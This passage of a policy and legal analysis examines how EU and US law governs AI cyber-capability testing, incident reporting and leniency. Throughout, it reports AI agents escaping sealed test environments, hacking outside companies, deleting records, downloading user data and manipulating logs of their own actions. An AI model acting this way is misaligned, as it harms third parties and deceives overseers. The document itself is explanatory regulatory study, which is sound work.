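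The Code asks signatories to bring out a model's full abilities in testing and to match what a realistic attacker could do with it. Their evaluation teams should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists, which in practice means testing with safeguards off. Signatories must normally also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

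These duties give developers a reason to run riskier tests, because testers may underestimate a model if they withhold tools or internet access. But a developer can do the testing that Article 55 requires in a sealed environment with copies of real software. So if its model broke into a stranger's system, the developer could not plausibly defend against a hacking charge or a negligence claim by saying that the Act had left it no choice.

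### Exempt and required at once

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, which seems to conflict with the duty in Article 55 to test the model's cyber capabilities before release. The two articles are compatible if Article 2(8) concerns how a developer runs the test and Article 55 concerns what the developer must have done by the time it puts the model on the market. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, support this reading because they call for evaluations especially before a model first goes on the market.

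Suppose a developer tests a model in March and offers it to European customers in June. Running the March test is exempt from the EU AI Act, so the Act does not regulate how the developer seals the test environment. But the Act requires documented results when the model is released in June, and the March test supplies them.

If the developer cancels the release in May, Article 55 probably never applies to the model. This matters because one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In its guidelines, however, the Commission treats a model's life as starting with its main training run and expects developers to assess risks from then on. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but developers that signed the Code have promised to assess risks throughout development anyway.

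The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. A security company's trial of its new penetration-testing agent on a client's live network, as in case C, might fit that definition. A developer's test of a general-purpose model's hacking ability fits less well, because hacking is not the model's intended purpose. An accidental escape, as in case D, fits least well, because nobody planned a real-world test.

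Losing the exclusion would change little for most of these tests, because the Act's detailed rules on real-world testing apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. More importantly, even excluded tests must comply with other EU law, so the exclusion does not protect developers from EU countries' criminal laws against hacking.

Article 2(6) also exempts models that a developer creates and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, warn that companies could use exemptions in ways that obey the Act's wording but defeat its aims. They cite the precedent of Japan, which used a research exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. A developer could similarly label an internal hacking model as research. That label would be hard to justify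 for a model the developer plans to sell, and doubtful for one whose test results shape the next product, because research must be the model's sole purpose.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is unclear what the Commission has since requested from individual developers, or whether it has asked about the summer's incidents. A developer must keep a description of its evaluation methods and results, so a request could reveal details of a test that the Act did not regulate at the time.

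### Four state laws

In the United States, four states had enacted laws on the most powerful ("frontier") models by August 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that California's and New York's laws and the EU's Code all call for developers to assess their models' dangerous abilities. But the two state laws leave developers much more freedom over how they do it than the Code does. A California State Assembly analysis described the state's law, SB 53, as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

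| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut Public Act 26-15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | Enacted; yearly audits from 2028 | Enacted in 2026 |
| Main companies covered | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers | Frontier developers |
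| Main duties | Publish a safety framework; assess catastrophic risks | Similar to California's | Similar, plus independent audits | Internal channels for raising risks; whistleblower protection |
| Internal tests | Covered where they bear on catastrophic risk | Probably covered in the same way | Probably covered in the same way | No general duty to test |
| Meaning of "cyberattack" | No mention of authorisation | No mention of authorisation | No mention of authorisation | Access must be unauthorised and impair data or a system |

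The timing and the description of Connecticut's narrower duties come from Tam, in *United States*, a lawyer's overview of frontier AI rules.

Of these laws, California's SB 53 covers the most of what developers do internally. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a model's development and use as well as its release. According to the law's official summary, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Testing a model with its safeguards off is internal use, so an assessment that ignored such tests would be incomplete. SB 53 does not count giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation as deployment, so sending a model to a firm like Irregular does not by itself require the developer to publish the report that accompanies a release.

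SB 53 treats a single incident as catastrophic only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. None of the disclosed 2026 incidents came close to that threshold. A developer could comply fully with SB 53, publish a careful framework and still run a test that breaks into a small company's database.

But the assessment must cover what a model could do as well as what it has done. An agent that can break into one company's servers without help might be able to break into a hospital's. A developer that has seen its models escape can hardly leave the escapes out of its next assessment, even if the damage so far has been small.

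### Cyberattacks and authorisation

The best comparison of how these laws affect security work comes from Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers. Its *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examines ten measures in seven states, including the four enacted laws. The measures create no offences or liability for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbour for authorised, good-faith security research that uses a frontier model.

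Laws in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut all list a similar danger, a model that carries out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That wording excludes an attack that a person directs step by step, but does not clearly exclude an authorised penetration test that an AI agent runs overnight, possibly unsupervised. In three of the states, only the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion excludes such a test.

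Connecticut avoids this problem. As Disclose.io points out, its law counts access as a cyberattack only if whoever gained it lacked or exceeded permission and the access corrupts data, damages a system or makes either unavailable. This brings the AI statute into line with hacking law, because a model that takes over the developer's own server in case A, or a consenting client's server in case C, has not carried out a cyberattack.

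Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack is narrower than hacking law in one respect, because it requires impairment of data or a system. A model that copies a stranger's files without changing anything has obtained information under the CFAA, but this would not be a cyberattack under Connecticut's definition. Claude Opus 4.7 did meet the impairment requirement when it deleted a company's records.

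Even Connecticut's wording, which keeps authorised tests out of a category of risk, is not a safe harbour. A developer may still treat a customer's authorised test as misuse and refuse to help. Disclose.io fears that duties to guard against cyberattacks will give developers another reason to refuse ambiguous security requests, though it calls this an inference and notes that developers refused such requests before the laws existed. The concern is reasonable for independent researchers and for evaluators that depend on a developer's goodwill, but less so for a developer testing its own models, because it can switch off its own filters.

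*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom appointed after vetoing a stricter bill, recommended legal protection for outside evaluators. SB 53 became law three months later without that protection. Like the private safe harbours, it would not have stopped a third party from suing over a break-in.

### The federal testing framework

The US government has no power to make developers submit their models for cyber tests before release. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump asked agencies to design a voluntary framework. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, describes a three-step process.

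First, agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model qualifies. A developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

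The 30 days therefore come before even a limited release. An unsigned draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also rules out using the framework to create mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

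The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but it did not publish the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The tests are meant to measure models' offensive abilities before wider release, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". Neither companies nor the government has to publish the results or say who took part, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News).

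There are some good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since models could train on a public benchmark and a list of hard targets could help criminals. Secrecy about the rules for running the tests is harder to justify. Outsiders cannot tell whether the tests run in a sealed environment, who watches them or what happens if a model gets out.

The order requires agencies to have safeguards for confidentiality, intellectual property and cybersecurity when they receive a model, but it does not limit the developer's liability. It does not authorise a developer or an agency to enter a third party's computer, and it creates no rights that a developer could enforce. Its instruction to prioritise AI-related hacking prosecutions makes no exception for tests.

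If an NSA test escaped into outside systems, the agency might rely on the CFAA's exemption for lawfully authorised intelligence activity, although an accidental intrusion is hard to describe as authorised. The exemption would not clearly protect the developer that supplied the model. Taking part in the framework might help a developer show that it was careful, but classified results would be hard to use in court.

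Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the framework voluntary in form but notes how many standards and procedures it creates. Congress could later make participation compulsory without having to develop a benchmark or review period. One pending bill would build on much of this framework.

### Proposals for compulsory tests and halts

The proposals before Congress and in California differ most in who tests a model and who can stop it. None had become law by December 1, 2026.

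The American AI Security Act, which representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would replace the voluntary review with a mandatory one. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release and after major changes, along with information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to examine each model for hacking and weapons-related abilities, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk reports that developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations to release a model, but could release it if the government missed its deadline.

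That last provision prevents an understaffed agency from blocking a model indefinitely, but it also means a model can be released before an understaffed agency finishes reviewing it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of another plan with a similar deadline, saying that its reviews bind developers only in proportion to the evaluator's capacity. If five developers submitted models in the same month and the NSA could test only three, the other two could be released without a completed review.

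Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a similar Senate bill earlier, in 2025, with compulsory tests run by a different agency, the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would require developers to test their models for serious risks, and evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review them regularly. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could halt a model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The bill would also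 override some state laws on disclosure and outside evaluation.

A judge protects developers from hasty or politically motivated orders, but a model that is already attacking computers could do a lot of damage before a hearing. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The bar on action by other agencies partly supports that argument.

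He thinks the draft is worse than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Large developers would need certification that they follow their chosen safety framework, and licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest developers' practices are good enough. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was reworking the bill in November so that it would override only weaker state laws.

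Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act focuses on stopping models and would give the Department of Homeland Security that power. Companies would have to be able to shut a model down, and ignoring an emergency order could cost them up to $20 million a day, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Lieu's office.

Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a broader SAFE AI Act on November 19. It would combine mandatory safety frameworks and outside checks with civil penalties and a targeted emergency power. States could adopt stricter rules, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs explicitly mentioned models that break out of test environments, but the sponsors were still writing the bill, so its requirements for testing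 are not yet known.

California's recommendations, released on November 18, are the most relevant to testing. The state would set baseline standards, and independent organisations would test models during training and development as well as at release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers would also need verified plans for containing their models. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license the testers and might assign them to developers rather than letting developers choose. A staff member at METR had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they examine.

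State officials could order a halt if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court afterwards, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials might have had a basis for an order on the second ground in case D, the Hugging Face attack, if they had known about it. The attack was nowhere near a catastrophe, but about 700 agents had escaped their developer's control.

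| Proposal | Who tests or checks | Reaches work before release? | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Only the final review | NSA recommendations, unless it misses the deadline |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developer and registered evaluators | Partly, through regular reviews of developers | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| FRONTIER Act | Certifiers, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Yes | Commerce Secretary |
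| SAFE AI Act outline | Developer, with outside checks | Unclear | Government, in an emergency |
| California's recommendations | Licensed independent organisations | Yes | State officials, with court review afterwards |

California may act before Congress does. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). A federal bill would be harder to pass, even though Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but doubts that a strong one could get the 67 needed to override a presidential veto.

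### The case for voluntary and compulsory testing

Supporters of voluntary testing want to avoid slowing American developers down. When the White House announced an industry accord in September, Vice President JD Vance praised working with companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Voluntary tests can also change as quickly as the models do, while a statute might require a method that is out of date within a year. Developers may share more with an agency that cannot punish them for what it finds.

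OpenAI's submission of Astra shows that a voluntary system can attract a leading developer, but it is little evidence of what a developer would do if it expected a bad result or was in a hurry. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, therefore argues that compliance must be mandatory and that the government must have final authority over standards. Gottheimer adds that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His point is strongest for classified threats, such as the methods of foreign intelligence services, and weaker for ordinary hacking tests, which firms like Irregular already run at scale.

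Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved towards supporting legal requirements since his company's draft leaked. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that on November 30 he proposed mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and independent tests backed by a government power to block unsafe models. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused, so the plan would make testing a legal duty without offering a safe harbour.

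Developers could object that it is unfair for the state to order them to run dangerous tests and then make them pay for the accidents. This objection would be strong if the law required tests on the open internet, but it is much weaker for tests that can be run in a sealed environment, where the developer still controls most of the risk. A fair compromise might protect a developer from liability only if it followed specific containment rules.

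A compulsory review just before release would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own testing and partly involved a model it never planned to sell. Requiring more tests could even lead to more escapes, so rules on how to run them may matter more than whether a government agency repeats them. Happe and colleagues suggest borrowing from biology, with review boards for the most dangerous hacking research and a rule that testers run models capable of sabotaging critical infrastructure only in isolation. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, while almost anyone can afford to run an AI agent.

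## Reporting duties and protection for those who report

When a test reaches someone else's system, American law rarely requires the developer to tell anyone. State AI laws mostly require reports after deaths, injuries or very large losses, and breach-notification laws usually place the duty on the victim of the hack. The EU's rules come closest to requiring a report. US federal agencies have asked developers to report incidents, but nobody has specified a penalty for not reporting. A stricter duty could lead developers to hide incidents, or avoid looking for them, if their reports can be used as evidence against them.

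### The triggers in state AI laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define identically. In their July commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena compared the Hugging Face break-in with the four categories in that definition:

| Category | Result required | The Hugging Face break-in |
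|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury | No injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes reality | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below the threshold |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Agents escaped but injured nobody |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

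The developer must report under the fourth category only if three elements are all present. First, the model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer. Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether this element was met, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence for it has been stronger since August, when OpenAI acknowledged attempts to manipulate the record of the agents' actions.

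The deception must also happen outside a test designed to elicit it. This requirement is probably met, since ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI.

The hardest element to establish is a material increase in catastrophic risk. The agents carried out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which SB 53 lists among the ways a catastrophe could arise. But Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible harm to some extent, and that a break-in with limited financial damage falls far short of mass casualties. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it did not have to report, though the August findings make that conclusion harder to defend.

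If the fourth category did apply, SB 53 gave OpenAI 15 days from discovery to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI learned of its role on July 20, so its deadline would have been August 4. The deadline shortens to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's law will allow 72 hours to report.

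The other 2026 incidents fit even less well. Nothing published suggests that Anthropic's models were trying to deceive Anthropic during the tests at Irregular. AISI and Trajectory Labs are not frontier developers, so the laws would not require them to report, whatever their agents did.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot know whether deception occurred, or whether risk has increased, until someone investigates, and that the purpose of a report is to start that investigation. They would require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced hacking or biological abilities, and safety or security failures, including those involving unreleased models. In an emergency, a developer could send a short notice and provide the details later. For less urgent events, it could send periodic reports, some combined and anonymised.

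Their proposal would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but "unexpected" is a vague trigger for companies whose tests are meant to produce surprises. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry body, recommends precise definitions and warns against deadlines that leave no time for proper analysis. Requiring a notice first and a full report later would deal with the deadline problem. For cyber tests, a more precise trigger would be an agent accessing a computer without permission from whoever controls it. Staff could recognise that without deciding whether the agent had been deceptive.

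Employees may know about an incident before the company decides to report it. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report that they reasonably believe the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the law. California also has a general whistleblower law for employees who report suspected illegality to the authorities. Neither law clearly protects an engineer who reports a model's escape that broke no law and did not come close to causing a catastrophe.

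### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
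- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A break-in at a software company does not obviously cause any of these. The best argument for reporting a break-in is that data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. For example, when Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk, it may have caused a breach of EU data protection rules if the users included people in Europe.

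The Code of Practice is clearer about hacking. Its signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach related to their model within five days of learning that the model was involved. They have two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Under the five-day deadline, OpenAI would have had until July 25 to report the Hugging Face break-in.

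The time limit starts when the company knows its model was involved, so leaving transcripts unread delays this deadline too. The duty may not cover the research model that OpenAI never planned to release, but it would cover GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on sale in the EU, as seems likely.

### Breach-notification laws

Ordinary breach-notification laws protect people whose personal data a company has lost. California requires businesses to notify affected residents within 30 days of discovering a breach. A business that holds data for someone else must tell the data's owner immediately. Under EU data-protection law, the organisation responsible for the data generally has 72 hours to tell the authorities.

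These duties fall on whoever held the data, so after a test goes wrong they generally apply to the victim, not the developer. This works badly when only the developer knows about the break-in. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, so they could not have reported the break-ins until Anthropic contacted them.

A US law from 2022 also requires companies in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, under rules that CISA was still finalising in early 2026. It too is mainly about victims, and it protects them by barring regulators from taking enforcement action using information obtained solely from such a report.

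Developers can be slow to report incidents when they have no clear duty to do so. OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days after the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, according to a security executive writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Australia has since accepted the recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks. Under the recommendations, officials would consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, but there would be no new duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

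### The White House statement on mandatory reporting

In October the White House said AI companies had to report security incidents. President Trump had just created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. After Anthropic disclosed that its agents had used government websites, the task force gave Axios a statement calling disclosure and repair a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

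The task force's leaders then warned companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, MeriTalk reported that the task force was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a binding duty already existed.

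The statement probably has no legal force of its own. A president can give orders to federal agencies but needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose duties on private companies. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because neither gave him the authority to do so. An agency with the necessary authority normally must publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it can bind anyone.

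President Biden's 2023 order on AI had a firmer legal basis. It required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of certain safety tests under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Published accounts of the October statement mention no comparable statute.

Developers still have good reasons to comply. The government is a large customer, and regulators have discretion over whom to investigate. National Law Review reports that, under an October memorandum, federal prosecutors should, when asked, notify the Justice Department's AI task force before seeking charges in AI cases. The task force might be less sympathetic to a company that had ignored the White House.

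Hiding an incident can be a crime even when no law requires reporting it. In 2016, hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers while the FTC was investigating an earlier breach. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged a $100,000 payment and had the hackers sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. The FTC is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, so staff who hid a new incident from it could face a similar charge. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is also a crime, even in a voluntary report.

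### Ten federal practices for training and testing

On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA set out ten practices in a document called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. Following them is voluntary, and they apply mainly to organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA singled out unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards".

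The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. These must be intended to limit the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. According to National Law Review, an action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

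| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls; 2. Prepare staff and the organisation | Allow network access only to approved addresses; start a run only if senior leaders accept the risk |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Test and protect the monitors | Plant "canaries" that reveal an agent outside its limits; keep agents away from the logs |
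| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence; 6. Stop unwanted activity | Keep time-stamped logs; pause similar agents; revoke credentials that agents have obtained |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify the government; 10. Share information publicly | Tell everyone whose system an agent compromised, even if it was not the final target |

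The definition of a control incident covers much more than the state laws do, because it does not require harm to an outsider. An agent took over OpenAI's package server at the start of July, which was probably a control incident because it compromised a security measure. An agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on May 8 looks like a near-miss. If the practices had existed then, OpenAI would have had reason to tell NIST and the NSA about both events before any agent entered Hugging Face.

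The seventh practice also addresses OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on July 7, a day before agents reached the internet again. Replaying the first compromise would not necessarily have revealed the new flaw that the agents used, but testing the whole environment again might have.

The tests at Irregular are harder to classify. A developer could argue that attacking a real company that shared the target's name was not "uninstructed". The better view is that the tester had implicitly limited the task to a simulation, since the definition covers implicit policies as well as explicit ones. The agencies' examples of control incidents also include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error.

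Attacks on the agent itself fall outside the definition. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into attacking someone, the agencies treat the action as instructed. The executive writing in TechRadar, whose company sells security services, considers this a blind spot. He also complains that the document offers too little to potential victims. Under the eighth practice, developers should notify victims and share timelines and transcripts with them, but there is little guidance for a company that discovers a strange agent on its network. His more useful criticism is that the agencies' list of what to monitor omits logins and access tokens. An escaped agent may be unable to rewrite victims' own login records, which makes them important evidence after a test in which agents faked some of the transcripts.

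The practices are not binding, but the lawyer who summarised them for National Law Review expects courts and insurers to use them as a benchmark of reasonable care. She also advises companies to consider running investigations through their lawyers, because legal privilege may then keep some documents out of a lawsuit. This is sensible for a company, but it could leave victims and other developers with less of the information that the practices encourage companies to share.

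NIST plans further guidance. It may split its main incident-response guide into one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

### Whose liability the task force wants to limit

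The Super Intelligence Force met again on November 12, and reports of the meeting conflict. According to Shorouk News, an Egyptian outlet relaying Bloomberg, an unnamed official said the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension. The stated aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents.

According to the administration's statement, reported in a Reuters story carried by CNA, members discussed how critical infrastructure providers could disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. Separately, Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The story mentions legal relief only for the infrastructure providers.

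Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force encouraged regulators not to take action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. He quotes a remark about organisations that recently "had reasonable protections in place". The official in Bloomberg's account also argued that agencies' standards for responding to cyber incidents may be out of date. That reasoning makes sense for a bank that an agent has hacked, but much less for the agent's developer.

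The relief therefore appears to be for victims, although a developer could benefit if someone attacked the developer's systems. In the July break-in, it might have protected Hugging Face from a regulator's complaint about its security, but not OpenAI from a complaint about its test. The relief is also only a recommendation to agencies, and it does not stop California's attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing.

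Victims may soon lose the protection of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that monitor their networks for threats and share what they learn. The act was due to expire in December 2026.

### Punishment and candour

One reason to protect developers that report incidents is that they may otherwise stay silent. In a brief on Gold Eagle, a federal initiative through which companies share newly discovered flaws, FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, argues that companies will hesitate to disclose information if doing so creates liability. A developer that reports an escaped agent gives regulators and plaintiffs evidence they might never have found. Clayton instead emphasises responsibility, saying of AI products that hack other people's websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." If reporting an escape spared developers all the consequences,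 they would have less reason to prevent one.

Two American systems try to combine reporting duties with protection for those who report. Aviation regulators adopted theirs after a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington on December 1, 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same hill during the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines. AI developers had a similar problem in 2026, when Anthropic looked for escapes only after OpenAI had announced one.

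The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, began receiving the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing the lessons. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for pilots who meet certain conditions. A separate FAA programme lets airlines and other companies disclose their own violations.

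The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has similarly offered reduced penalties since 1995 to companies that find, report and fix their own violations. It revised this audit policy in 2000.

| | FAA waiver for individuals | FAA programme for companies | EPA audit policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 10 days | Immediately after detection | 21 days |
| Who must find the violation first | No rule | The company | The company |
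| Repairs | No separate condition | A full plan to fix the cause | Usually within 60 days, plus steps to prevent a repeat |
| Main exclusions | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, incompetence, a violation in the past five years | Deliberate violations, doubts about the company's competence | Serious actual harm, imminent danger, breach of an order, repeat violations |
| Benefit | No fine or suspension | No fine | All or most of the punitive penalty removed |

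The EPA divides a fine into two parts, one based on how serious the violation was and the other on the money the company saved by breaking the rule. Suppose the first part is $200,000 and the second is $30,000. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays only the $30,000. If it meets every condition except having found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, the first part is cut by 75% and it pays $80,000 in total. The EPA usually recovers the savings, so a company cannot profit by breaking the rules and confessing later.

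### Whether leniency increases reporting

NASA has received more than two million reports, which shows that pilots use the system but not how many would have reported without protection. Under an earlier programme, which offers a better comparison, reports of near-collisions rose after the FAA promised immunity in 1968 and fell after it ended the promise in 1971.

Leniency can also weaken enforcement. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the planes keep carrying passengers for days. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine the following year, after its own inspectors complained, and later settled for $7.5 million.

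*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations under the EPA's audit policy if they had recently faced enforcement, or if the law gave them immunity for violations they disclosed. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that most of the violations companies disclosed were minor compared with those the EPA found itself. Leniency therefore seems to work best alongside a real chance of detection, and may do little to reveal the most serious violations.

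That is discouraging for AI testing, because no American regulator routinely inspects cyber-capability tests, and the threat of detection comes mostly from victims, journalists and employees. A regulator also has less to offer because, without a testing rule, it has no fine to waive. Neither model would stop a victim from suing for compensation.

### Applying the models to a failed test

Anthropic would have had a better claim to leniency than OpenAI under rules like the EPA's. It found its first three incidents through its own review and disclosed them within a week, and no victim or regulator is known to have complained before then. OpenAI learned of its role only after Hugging Face announced the attack, so it would have failed the requirement to find the problem first. The exclusion for serious harm could still have applied to Anthropic, since one of its models deleted a company's records.

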